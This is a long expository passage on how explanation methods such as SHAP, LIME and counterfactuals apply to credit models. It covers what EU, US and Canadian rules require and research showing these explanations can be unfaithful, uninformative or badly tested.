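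One reason for the delay was a shortage of technical standards. A company that follows an official harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published their first harmonised standard for the Act, on quality management, in October 2026, when the others were still in development. If the EU specifies a test for explanations, it will most likely do so in the standards on transparency and human oversight.

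Until then, providers must largely judge for themselves what counts as transparent enough. An accredited outside body assesses compliance for some high-risk systems, but providers certify others themselves.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American law has dealt with a similar problem for much longer. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant specific reasons or explain how to get them. Stating that the applicant failed to reach the required score isn't enough.

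The official commentary on Regulation B, which puts the Act into practice, requires lenders to give reasons that accurately describe the factors they actually considered or scored, without leaving out a main reason. For example, if a lender refused a loan because of the age of the applicant's car, it must say so, even if the applicant cannot see what a car's age has to do with repaying debt.

The commentary gives lenders more freedom in how they identify the main reasons. It describes two acceptable methods, both designed for scoring systems that award points for each factor. A lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average among applicants who only just qualified, or among all applicants. Choosing between these averages is much like choosing the reference point for Shapley values.

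For the toy lender, the choice of reference can decide whether a refused applicant receives a reason, even though the model stays the same. An applicant with savings but a low income scores 1, and the lender refuses the loan. If the reference is someone with neither savings nor a high income, Shapley values give income 0 and savings +1. These values add up correctly, but they contain no reason for the refusal. If the reference is a successful applicant with both, income gets −3 and savings 0, which points to the low income as the reason.

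In May 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a circular stating that lenders could not use a model so complex that they were unable to give specific and accurate reasons for its decisions. In a footnote, the CFPB warned that post-hoc explanations only approximate the model, that lenders must still be able to validate the accuracy of the approximation, and that this may be impossible for models that are hard to interpret.

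That footnote is very close to the argument for validation, and it came from an agency that can enforce the law. In a second circular, in 2023, the CFPB warned lenders against ticking the nearest reason on a standard form when the real reason was different. It reportedly withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents.

Withdrawing the circulars did not change the Act or Regulation B, so lenders must still give accurate reasons. A lender using SHAP probably can't be confident that its reasons are accurate without testing the method. But lenders no longer have official guidance to test it, and a customer who suspects that the reasons are wrong would have to argue from the regulation alone.

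### What bank supervisors expect

Supervisors care mostly about whether a bank's models could lead to losses or unlawful decisions, and less about the letter a particular customer receives. They have long required banks to validate models, so they are the most obvious people to require validation of explanation methods too.

American supervisors have recently moved towards fewer requirements. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), issued with two other agencies in April 2026, replaced the 2011 guidance, SR 11-7. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It is not enforceable, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance still covers a conventional neural network that scores loan applications,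 but it excludes generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence.

Much of the guidance is about validating models, and it includes explanation methods as one way to do this. When a model has little theory behind it, "interpretability measures" may be a practical way to assess its design. The guidance does not discuss whether the measures themselves are sound. If a bank approved a model because its SHAP values looked reasonable, it would be relying on a method that nobody had checked.

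A careful bank could read the guidance as requiring it to validate its explanation methods just as it validates its credit models. The guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. SHAP and LIME arguably fit that definition, since both use statistical techniques to estimate how much each feature contributed.

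The change also removed older material on explainability. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, withdrew the agency's 2021 handbook on model risk management. Under that handbook, someone had to determine whether a hard-to-evaluate model was explainable enough for its use. The agencies plan to ask for information on how banks use AI, including generative and agentic systems, so the guidance may change again.

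*Managing explanations*, a paper from the Bank for International Settlements' Financial Stability Institute, gives the most detailed account of the problem from a supervisor's point of view. Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) reviewed guidelines from authorities in five countries and found that only a couple mentioned explainability explicitly. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates had the strictest guidelines on bought-in software. It considers a third-party model unfit for purpose if the firm using it does not fully understand it. Many of the British firms that said they only partly understood their AI would have trouble meeting that standard.

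Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn that current methods can produce explanations that are plausible but false, and that an explanation can change drastically after a small change in the data. There is also no universally accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct or complete.

They nevertheless suggest that supervisors could require inherently explainable models for critical activities, or at least "sufficiently informative" explanation techniques, preferably several at once. They would allow exceptions for a complex model that clearly outperforms simpler ones, if its shortfall in explainability is limited. The bank would also need safeguards, such as close monitoring, human oversight and automatic mechanisms that stop the model in extreme conditions.

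The safeguards are sensible because they work even if the explanations are wrong. The condition about a limited shortfall is harder to apply. A supervisor would have to judge how well a model's explanations describe it, and Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out that there is no accepted way to measure this. A bank with a poor explanation method might appear to have a smaller shortfall than one that admitted it couldn't explain its model.

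In Canada, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) will apply its *Guideline E-23* to all federally regulated financial institutions, including banks and insurers, from 1 May 2027. Institutions will have to decide how explainable each model needs to be, considering its purpose, autonomy and possible effects on customers. Reviewers independent of the developers can then evaluate whether the model meets that level. During the consultation, firms asked for more guidance on explainability, and OSFI added some for every stage of a model's life.

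The independent review is useful because developers have an interest in approving their own work. But the guideline concerns how much explanation a model needs, and contains no test of whether the explanation is correct. A reviewer could approve a model because it produces a clear chart for every decision, without checking any of the charts against the model's behaviour.

The table compares the main rules. None of them prescribes a test for correctness, so the last column shows only whether an explanation has to be correct.

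| Rule | Who explains to whom | Applies from | Must the explanation be correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Company to the person affected by an automated decision | May 2018 | Yes, it must describe the procedure actually applied |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Lender to consumer | 20 November 2026 | Not stated; it must be clear and comprehensible |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Provider to deployer | 2 December 2027 (Annex III); 2 August 2028 (Annex I) | Not stated, but overseers must be able to interpret outputs correctly |
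| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployer to the person affected | Unclear; probably 2 December 2027 at the latest | Not stated; it must be clear and meaningful |
| US Regulation B | Lender to refused applicant | Already in force | Yes, it must describe the factors actually scored |
| US guidance SR 26-2 | No duty to customers; banks assess their own models | April 2026, not enforceable | Not stated |
| Canada's Guideline E-23 | Institution to its reviewers and other stakeholders | 1 May 2027 | Not stated |

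### Working out what the law needs from a method

Even without an official test, lawyers and engineers can ask what an explanation must be like to serve a law's purpose. Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024) did this in *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* for three areas of mainly European and German law: the right to an explanation under the GDPR, the duties of company directors, and the law on unsafe products.

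In its 2011 ISION judgment, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that company directors who take expert advice on matters they don't understand must choose an independent and qualified expert, provide all the necessary information, and carefully check that the advice is plausible. A director who skips the check may have to compensate the company for any loss. Legal scholars broadly agree that similar requirements should apply when the advice comes from a model, but disagree about what the plausibility check would involve.

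Some argue that the director only has to compare the model's recommendation with market knowledge, experience and intuition, since nobody asks a human expert to explain what happened in their brain. Fresz and colleagues reply that a director has to examine the advice itself for wrong assumptions, missing information and contradictions. They consider correctness, their term for faithfulness, crucial because an explanation that misrepresents the model could hide all of these.

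Their reply is convincing, but it also shows how weak the check is. A director has little besides prior knowledge to judge an explanation by, and so will accept a false explanation that agrees with that knowledge and may reject a faithful one that is surprising.

Fresz and colleagues found correctness necessary in all three areas. For directors and for people affected by decisions, they also wanted an estimate of how likely the explanation is to be right. They concluded that current methods fall short on both. This matters somewhat less for product safety, where engineers can use an imperfect method to look for faults, as researchers did with the watermark on the horse photographs. But finding some faults does not show that there are no others, which is what a manufacturer would most like to prove.

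Fresz and colleagues suggest using several explanation methods and checking whether they agree, as a substitute for guaranteed correctness. They acknowledge that agreement doesn't prove the explanations right and that there is no established way to settle a disagreement. The toy lender's successful applicant would have faced such a disagreement, since savings got anywhere from 0 to 2 points depending on the method and reference point. Even when methods agree, they could be wrong in the same way. LIME and SHAP, for example, both change or replace inputs, so both could be wrong if the model behaves strangely on unrealistic inputs.

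For the right to an explanation, Fresz and colleagues recommend giving people feature attributions as well as counterfactuals, because a counterfactual alone reveals little about how the model reached its decision. The CJEU later suggested in CK's case that it could be enough to tell people how changed data would affect the result. Adding attributions would tell people more, but attributions are harder to check than counterfactuals.

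Fresz and colleagues did not try to specify how a company should validate an explanation method. There is no consensus on the best way to evaluate one, and different evaluation methods can give contradictory results.

In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) rated ten explanation methods that work with any kind of model, scoring each from 1 to 5 on seven properties. They then worked out which properties each part of the AI Act requires. In their reading, an explanation under Article 86 should include all the features that influenced the output and no others. It should also be short, stay stable when the input changes slightly, and be at least partly resistant to manipulation.

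The total is the average of three groups of properties: faithfulness, robustness and simplicity. SHAP received 5 for both faithfulness properties, 4 for stability, 4 for resistance to manipulation and 3 for brevity. Resistance to manipulation has half weight because Article 86 requires it only partly. With each score divided by 5, the calculation is

$$S = \frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{5+5}{2\times 5} + \frac{4+0.5\times 4}{1.5\times 5} + \frac{3}{5}\right) = \frac{1.0+0.8+0.6}{3} = 0.80$$

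This was the highest total for Article 86. LIME's scores give 0.40 by the same formula.

The calculation is clear, but the scores it uses are judgements. Sovrano and colleagues based them on published research because they had no general way to measure these properties across different methods. ChatGPT drafted the scores, and the researchers revised every one. They warn that a high total does not prove legal compliance, and intend the ranking as a guide to which methods are most promising.

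They also found that changing the legal weights by up to 0.2 did not change the ranking. The scores themselves have a larger effect. If SHAP had received 3 instead of 5 for the two faithfulness properties, its total would have fallen to 0.67, just behind the 0.68 for Anchors, a method that explains decisions with short if-then rules.

A lower score for SHAP would be easy to defend. One version of SHAP can give credit to a feature that the model never uses, and Fresz and colleagues say that SHAP's explanations are not necessarily correct. Sovrano and colleagues reserve the top score for exact SHAP values, but software often has to estimate them. The total of 0.80 also describes SHAP in general, not its use with a particular lender's model or data. A lender could reasonably use the ranking to choose a method, but would still need separate evidence that the reasons it sends to applicants are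 the ones its model used.

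## What it means for an explanation to be correct

Two explanation methods can give a lender different reasons for the same decision. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two said they almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 said they had often seen the results conflict.

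The interviewees cared about which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each one counted for or against the decision. One described a loan refusal where a past bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another. Differences in the numbers themselves did not bother the interviewees. Twenty-four of them pointed out that methods such as LIME and SHAP calculate different quantities, so their values shouldn't be expected to match.

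Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. Four of them compare the top few features in two explanations:

- Feature agreement is the share of features that appear in both lists.
- Rank agreement counts only features that appear in both lists at the same position.
- Sign agreement counts only features that appear in both lists and push the output in the same direction.
- Signed rank agreement requires the same position and the same direction.

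The remaining two compare how both explanations order a set of features that the user chooses. Rank correlation runs from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse order, and pairwise rank agreement is the share of feature pairs that both explanations put in the same order.

For example, if one method lists income, debts and age as the top three features and another lists debts, income and savings, feature agreement is two thirds but rank agreement is zero.

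The researchers applied six explanation methods to models trained on four datasets. For a network that predicted COMPAS risk scores from seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for some defendants. For a network that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs had a rank agreement below 0.1 on the top 11 words. For photographs, LIME and SHAP agreed closely when both scored the same large patches, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but two gradient-based methods that scored single pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

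In a separate study, 25 people from universities and companies looked at pairs of explanations for COMPAS predictions and said which they would rely on when the two conflicted. They chose SHAP in 67% of the conflicts that involved it, and a method that multiplies the gradient by the input in 7% of those that involved it. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or how recent it was. Another third concerned whether an explanation matched their intuition, which is again plausibility. Of the 14 participants who had met such conflicts in their own work, seven used a personal rule of thumb, five had no way to resolve them, and two suggested measuring faithfulness.

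### When both explanations are right

A conflict doesn't prove that either method is wrong. The applicant refused by the toy lender got different Shapley values from two reference points, and both sets were correct. One explained why the applicant scored more than someone with neither savings nor a high income, and the other why they scored less than someone with both.

The two main versions of SHAP differ similarly in how they fill in unknown features. The interventional version draws values from the whole population, while the conditional version draws values that fit the known features.

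For example, a lender could use an applicant's income as the score. The model does not use spending, which has a correlation of 0.8 with income. Both are measured in standard deviations from the average, and the applicant is at 1 on both. Interventional SHAP gives income 1 and spending 0. Conditional SHAP gives spending 0.4, the average of two cases: learning the applicant's spending first raises the expected score from 0 to 0.8, and learning it second adds nothing. Income gets the other 0.6.

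In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that the right version of SHAP values depends on the task. They trained a model to predict defaults on loans from LendingClub, an online lender, and ranked each applicant's features by both versions. They then replaced the features with average values in ranked order. The predicted risk fell much further with the interventional ranking, because the other version can give a high rank to features that the model ignores, and changing those has no effect.

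Their other task was to find genes. They took real measurements of gene activity from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of the 1,000 genes. The conditional ranking found more of the 40. Their model tended to pick one gene from a group of correlated ones, and conditional SHAP gave some credit to the genes the model had left out.

Specialists still disagree about which version should be the default. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), some recommend the interventional version for almost everything. Others prefer the conditional version for managing risk, because the interventional one runs the model on combinations of features that never occur in real data.

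Explanation methods that agree can share the same error. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, therefore treat agreement as a good sign only if each method also gives consistent results when the case changes slightly. Engineers can also train a model so that different methods explain it more similarly, as *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes. A bank that did this would see fewer conflicts between explanations, but would still need other evidence that they were right.

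Testing whether an explanation is correct requires a definition of "correct." Researchers have proposed several, and three matter most here: faithfulness to the model, association with the real-world outcome, and informativeness.

### Faithfulness to the model

*Correct Explanations and How to Define Them* (Singh and Cyras) calls an explanation sound if the model behaves as the explanation describes. This is easy to check for a counterfactual, but for a feature attribution, people first have to agree on what model behaviour a feature's score describes.

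The toy lender's successful applicant scored 4, and Shapley values gave 2.5 of those points to income. Without a high income, the applicant would score 1, a drop of 3 points. The two figures differ because the model awards one point for having income and savings together, and Shapley values split that point between the two features. The 2.5 is an accurate average over two orderings, but many readers would mistake it for the number of points the applicant would lose without a high income.

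Correctness is harder to judge for a feature that the model never receives. Suppose a lender removes ethnicity from its data, but postcode and shopping habits together reveal it. An explanation that is strictly faithful to the model's formula correctly gives ethnicity zero credit, yet the model may still treat ethnic groups very differently. Conditional SHAP can give credit to the missing feature. Chen and colleagues left body mass index out of a model that predicted deaths among 25,535 Americans, and conditional SHAP still gave it credit because it was correlated with features the model did use. They suggest that this could help to detect hidden discrimination, though simpler checks for correlation could do the same.

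Features that nearly duplicate each other cause a different problem. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of such features can be faithful to the model, stable when the model is retrained, and complete, meaning that it puts every pair of features in order. If salary and monthly deposits carry almost the same information, one training run may produce a lending model that relies mostly on salary, and the next may produce one that relies mostly on deposits. A faithful ranking has to change with the model, so it can't be stable. The lender could call the two features tied, but then the ranking would no longer be complete.

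### Association with the real-world outcome

People often use an explanation to learn about the world as well as the model. If a heat map highlights a region of the brain, a doctor may conclude that the region has something to do with the disease. Haufe and colleagues therefore propose a further condition, the statistical association property. A method has this property if it gives importance only to features that are statistically related to the target, which is the outcome the model is trying to predict. In symbols, if $e_j$ is the importance of feature $X_j$ and $Y$ is the target, then

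$$e_j \neq 0 \;\Rightarrow\; X_j \text{ and } Y \text{ are not independent.}$$

Many popular methods lack this property, and one of their examples shows why:

$$X_1 = Y - X_2, \qquad X_2 \text{ independent of } Y.$$

A bank account makes the example concrete. Let $Y$ be the money a customer normally has available, $X_2$ a one-off payment that has just left the account, and $X_1$ the balance that remains. All three are in thousands of euros above or below the average, and the size of the payment is unrelated to what the customer normally has. The bank sees only the balance and the payment, and wants to estimate $Y$. The best model adds the payment back:

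$$f(X_1,X_2) = X_1 + X_2 = Y.$$

A customer with $Y=1$ and $X_2=3$ has a balance of −2. The model correctly returns −2 + 3 = 1. With zero as the reference point, Shapley values give −2 to the balance and +3 to the payment. The payment gets the larger share, even though on its own it carries no information about the customer's normal funds.

The payment is a suppressor variable, a feature that is unrelated to the target but improves the prediction by removing noise from another feature. Suppressors are common in real data. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) describes a blood marker whose normal level differs between men and women, for a disease that is equally common in both. A good model uses the patient's sex to correct the marker. A doctor who sees that sex was important to the model might wrongly conclude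 that it affects the risk of disease.

Other methods have the same problem with the bank account. The gradient is 1 for both features. Conditional SHAP does even worse, although it takes correlations into account. If normal funds and payments both follow bell curves of equal width, it gives the balance 0 and the payment the full +1. A counterfactual can also lead the bank to give bad advice. If the customer needed a score of 2, the smallest change, measured by straight-line distance, would add 0.5 to both features, so the bank would tell the customer that a larger payment would have helped. But a larger payment would have reduced the balance by the same amount and left the score unchanged.

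In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) worked out formulas for a similar two-feature problem. Gradients, LIME, counterfactuals and both versions of SHAP all gave importance to the suppressor. Its weight in the model can be more than twice that of the informative feature, so considering only the top-ranked features may not exclude it. A few methods gave it zero importance, including Pattern, which measures how each feature varies with the model's output across the data. In the bank's case, the output equals $Y$ and payments don't vary with $Y$, so Pattern would give the payment zero importance.

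A defender of SHAP could reasonably reply that +3 is accurate, because the model does add the payment to the balance. SHAP is meant to describe the model rather than the world, so the mistake is the customer's if they infer that big spenders are better borrowers.

Haufe and colleagues reply that a faithful account of the formula is not enough for some uses of explanations. A regulator who finds that a hiring model gives weight to an applicant's sex wants to know whether the model discriminates. It might, or it might be using sex to remove a bias from another feature, such as a test on which men and women of equal ability score differently. The attribution can be the same in both cases. A doctor who compares explanations with medical knowledge could reject an accurate model because it gives weight to a suppressor, and anyone looking for causes of a disease could be misled in the same way.

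The reply is sound for a lender that has to list the factors it actually scored, as American law requires, because the payment is one of them. It is a much weaker defence of selling SHAP as a way to detect bias, because the regulator needs exactly the information that SHAP leaves out. Simplifying the model doesn't solve the problem either. Anyone can read the bank's two-term model, but they still have to know how payments and balances are related to interpret it correctly.

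In images, the problem affects the best-known success of heat maps, which was showing that a model used a watermark on horse photographs as a shortcut. *Feature salience* (2026) points out that a watermark can also be a suppressor. If it covers part of an object and is equally common on every kind of picture, a good model may use it to infer what lies underneath. A bright watermark on a heat map could therefore indicate a fault or a useful correction. To tell which, someone has to check how often the watermark appears on each kind of picture.

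The statistical association property gives a questionable result when features are informative only in combination. For example, a fraud detector might flag a card payment whenever the card and the shop are from different countries. If there are two countries, and cards and shops are equally likely to come from either, neither the card's country nor the shop's reveals anything about fraud on its own. The property therefore rules out giving either feature any importance, although together they determine the answer. Martin and Haufe (2026) accept this objection in *cc-Shapley* and conclude that judging features one at a time is not enough.

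They propose using knowledge about causes instead. In their main example, a patient eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. The glucose reading is

$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + \text{noise},$$

where $C$ is the carbohydrate in the breakfast in grams and $Y$ is 1 if the patient has diabetes. A reading of 133 is what one would expect from a healthy patient who ate 120 grams, or from a diabetic one who ate 20. For a given reading, then, a bigger breakfast makes diabetes less likely. Ordinary Shapley values reflect this and make carbohydrates look protective. Martin and Haufe's version calculates what would happen if someone set the glucose level directly, which breaks its link with breakfast, and so gives carbohydrates no importance.

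This works because we already know that breakfast raises glucose and doesn't cure diabetes. For a credit model with hundreds of features, nobody has a reliable diagram of what causes what, and data alone generally isn't enough to build one.

### Informativeness

An explanation can be perfectly faithful and still be useless. If a bank explains a score of 1 by repeating that the score is 1, its explanation is true but uninformative. Günther and colleagues therefore ask whether an explanation adds anything to the prediction.

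Their definition starts from what the recipient already knows, which they represent as a set $\mathcal{F}$ of models that the real model $f$ might be. An applicant with data $x_0$ learns the score $f(x_0)$. This rules out every model that would have given a different score. The explanation $\mathcal{E}(f,x_0)$ then rules out every model that would have had a different explanation:

$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}} = \{g \in \mathcal{F} : g(x_0) = f(x_0)\}$$

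$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}} = \{g \in \mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}} : \mathcal{E}(g,x_0) = \mathcal{E}(f,x_0)\}$$

The second set could be only trivially smaller. Decision trees, which sort cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, have outputs that stay flat and then jump, so their gradient is almost always zero. Learning that it is zero rules out only the trees that jump at exactly the applicant's values.

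The definition therefore sets a stricter condition, based on the combinations of predictions that the models in $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$ could give for other inputs picked at random. The explanation is informative if there is some chance that it rules out at least one of these combinations. If there is no such chance, however many inputs are picked, the explanation provides no reliable information about how the model treats anyone else.

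Two simple models show how this can happen with gradients. Suppose a lender scores applicants on income alone and approves scores of 1.25 or more. An applicant with an income of 1 scores 1 and gets refused. The explanation is that the score rises by one point for each extra unit of income. Both of these models fit:

$$f(x) = x, \qquad g(x) = x - 4(x-1)^2$$

At $x=1$, $f$ and $g$ both have a value of 1 and a gradient of 1. If the lender uses $f$, the applicant will get the loan once their income reaches 1.25. If it uses $g$, the score peaks at about 1.06 and then falls, so no income is enough. The applicant can't tell which model the lender uses.

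A limit on how quickly the gradient can change would help. If the lender could guarantee that it never changes by more than 0.5 per unit of income, $g$ would be impossible, because its gradient changes by 8. An applicant whose income rose to 1.5 would then score at least

$$1.5 - \tfrac{1}{2}(0.5)(0.5)^2 = 1.4375,$$

which is enough for the loan.

Günther and colleagues proved results of this kind for several methods. In the table, a tree's depth is the largest number of tests it can apply to one case. An anchor is an if-then rule that covers the applicant and usually predicts the model's decision correctly.

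| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any smooth function, even one with a limit on its steepness | There are limits on both the steepness and how quickly the gradient changes |
| SHAP, interventional version | A tree of any depth | The tree's depth has a limit |
| Anchor with some exceptions | A tree of any depth | The tree's depth has a limit |
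| Anchor without exceptions | None of the classes studied | Always, for trees of any depth |
| Counterfactual that may not be the nearest | A tree of any depth, or any continuous function | The tree's depth has a limit, or the function's steepness does and the applicant also gets the score of the altered application |
| Counterfactual that is certainly the nearest | None of the classes studied | Always, for trees of any depth and continuous functions |

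An applicant's SHAP values depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs for people who share at least one exact feature value with the applicant, even though SHAP runs the model on inputs far from the applicant's. A very deep tree can therefore give any outputs for any finite group of people who share none of the applicant's feature values and still produce the same SHAP values for this applicant.

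The nearest counterfactual is informative because no smaller change to the input would alter the decision. Practical software rarely guarantees this, since it searches for a nearby change and may miss a closer one.

Where the table lists a single explanation as uninformative, any finite number of them is uninformative too, although for anchors Günther and colleagues proved this only for rules that don't overlap. This should worry auditors who plan to understand a complex model from a large sample of SHAP values.

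The results cover only tabular data, with text and images left for later work. An auditor with a thousand explanations might reasonably think that a wildly irregular model is unlikely, but under the theory, a model is ruled out only if it is impossible. But the standard for calling an explanation informative is very low. It only has to restrict the model's behaviour in a tiny region around the applicant, which may be far too little to act on.

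The recipient of an explanation also needs to know something about the model. An applicant doesn't benefit from the bank's decision tree being shallow if the bank never tells them.

### The impossibility theorems

Günther and colleagues ask whether an explanation rules out anything at all. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, start from the questions people actually ask, such as whether a higher income would raise the score. Their theorems apply to methods with two properties:

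- Completeness means that the attributions add up to the model's output minus its average output at the reference. (This differs from a complete ranking.)
- Linearity means that if the model simply adds up separate effects, each feature's attribution depends only on its own effect.

SHAP has both properties. So does integrated gradients, which adds up the gradients along a straight line from the reference to the input.

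With one feature, completeness alone is enough to cause trouble. Take a lender that scores applicants on income, an applicant with an income of 1, and a reference of 0. Here are two possible models:

$$A(x) = x, \qquad B(x) = 3x - 2x^2$$

Both models give 0 at the reference and 1 for the applicant, so any complete method gives income +1 for both. But if the applicant's income rises to 1.1, model $A$'s score rises to 1.1 and model $B$'s drops to 0.88. An applicant who sees "+1 for income" can't tell whether earning more would help, because the attribution describes the change in score between the reference and the applicant, not the effect of a further increase in income.

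The general theorem needs two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to vary continuously within a range around the applicant's value, and at least part of the reference data must lie outside that range. Second, the set of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour near the applicant with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy the second assumption.

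Now suppose an auditor uses the attribution to decide between two behaviours, such as "rises with income" and "falls with income". Let $a$ be the auditor's chance of being right in the worst case when the score rises, and $b$ the same when it falls. The theorem states that

$$a + b \leq 1.$$

Tossing a coin gives ½ + ½ = 1, so the auditor isn't guaranteed to do better than guessing. The proof constructs pairs like $A$ and $B$ for any two behaviours the auditor might want to tell apart.

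Bilodeau and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that this problem is not limited to rare worst cases like $B$. First, they studied a simple family of models, $f(x) = ax^n - x$ with $a$ drawn at random, and proved that for a suitable reference the attribution has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time. Second, they trained networks on eight standard datasets, five tabular (including one on credit approval) and three of images. They tested whether attributions could be used to tell which direction of change in a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test.

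Simpler methods sometimes did better. Gradients and LIME clearly beat guessing on some of the tabular datasets, probably because the networks had learned fairly simple functions. On images, all the methods were close to guessing. The networks were small, and the image tests covered single pixels, which few people would ask about. The experiments show that the problem occurs outside contrived models, but not how often it would affect a particular bank.

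Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study that used Shapley values to judge eligibility rules for cancer trials. In that study, researchers took values near zero to mean that a rule had no effect on how the treatment's results compared with the alternative. The theorem shows that this doesn't follow, because a feature's positive and negative effects can cancel out.

The theorems don't rule out every use of these methods. If the model is linear, SHAP recovers its behaviour exactly. For a small enough change, the gradient gives the right answer, and it would distinguish $A$ from $B$ because their gradients are +1 and −1. This is consistent with Günther and colleagues' negative result for gradients. How small the change must be depends on the model and can't be determined from the gradient.

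The most reliable option is to run the model many times on altered inputs. To find out whether an output changes by more than 1% when a feature changes by up to 5%, given a suitable limit on the model's steepness, Bilodeau and colleagues' formula for a single feature gives

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2 \times 0.01}{0.05}\right)^{5} \approx 0.92.$$

Five runs would therefore detect the effect 92% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows very quickly when features change together. For ten pixels of a watermark, the estimate is about 20,000 runs. A bank could easily run its own model that many times, but a customer usually can't run it even once.

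### How SHAP can pass one test and fail another

Sovrano and colleagues gave SHAP top marks for faithfulness when they rated methods against the AI Act, but a faithful explanation can still be wrong by Haufe and colleagues' condition. In the bank account example, that condition makes SHAP's +3 for the payment a mistake. Yet if the bank replaces the payment with the average, the model's output does fall by 3, from the correct answer of 1 to −2, so a test that deletes features to see whether they matter would confirm the explanation. Wilming and colleagues found that such tests give credit to suppressors just as SHAP does.

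Whether the two SHAP values are informative depends on what the customer already knows about the model. A customer who knows that the model is a weighted sum, and that each feature's average is zero, can divide each SHAP value by the feature's value to get its weight. Both weights are 1, so the customer now knows the entire model. A customer who knows only that the model might be a tree of any depth can't use the same two values to rule out anything about how it treats other people.

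A developer who wants to know whether the bank can stop collecting data on payments can use the SHAP values alone, because the model needs that data. A regulator who wants to know whether people who make large payments are better borrowers would also have to look at repayment records. A customer who wants to know what to change before applying again would do better to ask the bank to run the model on a few realistic alternatives in which the balance and the payment change together.

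## How explanation methods are tested, and what the tests miss

Because nobody knows the correct explanation of a deep network, researchers test explanation methods indirectly. They scramble the network and see whether the explanation changes, delete the features that the explanation ranks highest, set the network a problem whose answer they already know, or compare the explanation with an expert's markings. These tests have exposed serious faults in popular methods. But each can pass a bad method or fail a good one, and different tests often rank different methods as best.

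### Scrambling the network

An explanation of a trained network should depend on what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They made a saliency map for an image, replaced the network's trained weights with random numbers, and made the map again. A network with random weights can't recognise anything, so if the two maps look the same, the map can't be showing what the network learned.

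"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" randomized the layers of a trained network one after another, starting at the output, until the whole network was random. Gradient maps changed, and so did the maps from Grad-CAM, a method common in radiology software. But the maps from Guided Backpropagation, which computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero on the way back, barely changed even when no trained weights were left. These maps look sharp and convincing, much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that traces outlines in a picture without using a network.

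A second version of the test uses networks trained on scrambled labels. These networks memorised the scrambled labels for more than 95% of their training images but did no better than guessing on new ones. If a method gives the same explanation for such a network as for a properly trained one, the explanation can't show how images relate to labels. Guided Backpropagation did badly on this version too, and its map for a handwritten zero still highlighted most of the digit.

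For integrated gradients, the result depended on how the researchers compared the maps. After they had scrambled several blocks of layers, the outline of a bird was still visible, and ranking the pixels by absolute value gave a similar order to before. But the signs of the values, which show whether each pixel counted for or against the prediction, became random almost immediately. The maps stayed similar partly because the method multiplies by the input. With a black reference image, a black background pixel gets a value of zero from any network, trained or not, so two maps of a digit on a black background match across most of the image.

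Some researchers have since used the test as the only reason to choose or reject a method. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, argue that it isn't good enough for that. Their first objection is that it rewards noise. Researchers often compare the maps with a measure called structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images. For two maps $A$ and $B$ with the same average brightness, it reduces to

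$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the maps, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance and $C$ is a small constant. Suppose an explanation method ignores the network and returns fresh random noise every time. The covariance is then about zero. If each map has a variance of 0.05 and $C$ is 0.0009, a usual value for maps scaled from 0 to 1, the similarity is 0.0009/0.1009, or about 0.01. The test would give this useless method an almost perfect score. Gradient maps of deep networks resemble noise, which may be part of the reason they do so well.

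The other objection concerns networks that are only partly random. If the lower layers don't respond to some part of an image, the upper layers can't either, whether they are trained or random. When Binder and colleagues kept the lower layers of an image classifier and scrambled the rest, plain areas such as a lake's surface remained unimportant. In networks with skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged, scrambling a single layer may have little effect on the output. A faithful map should then barely change, but the test would penalise it for that.

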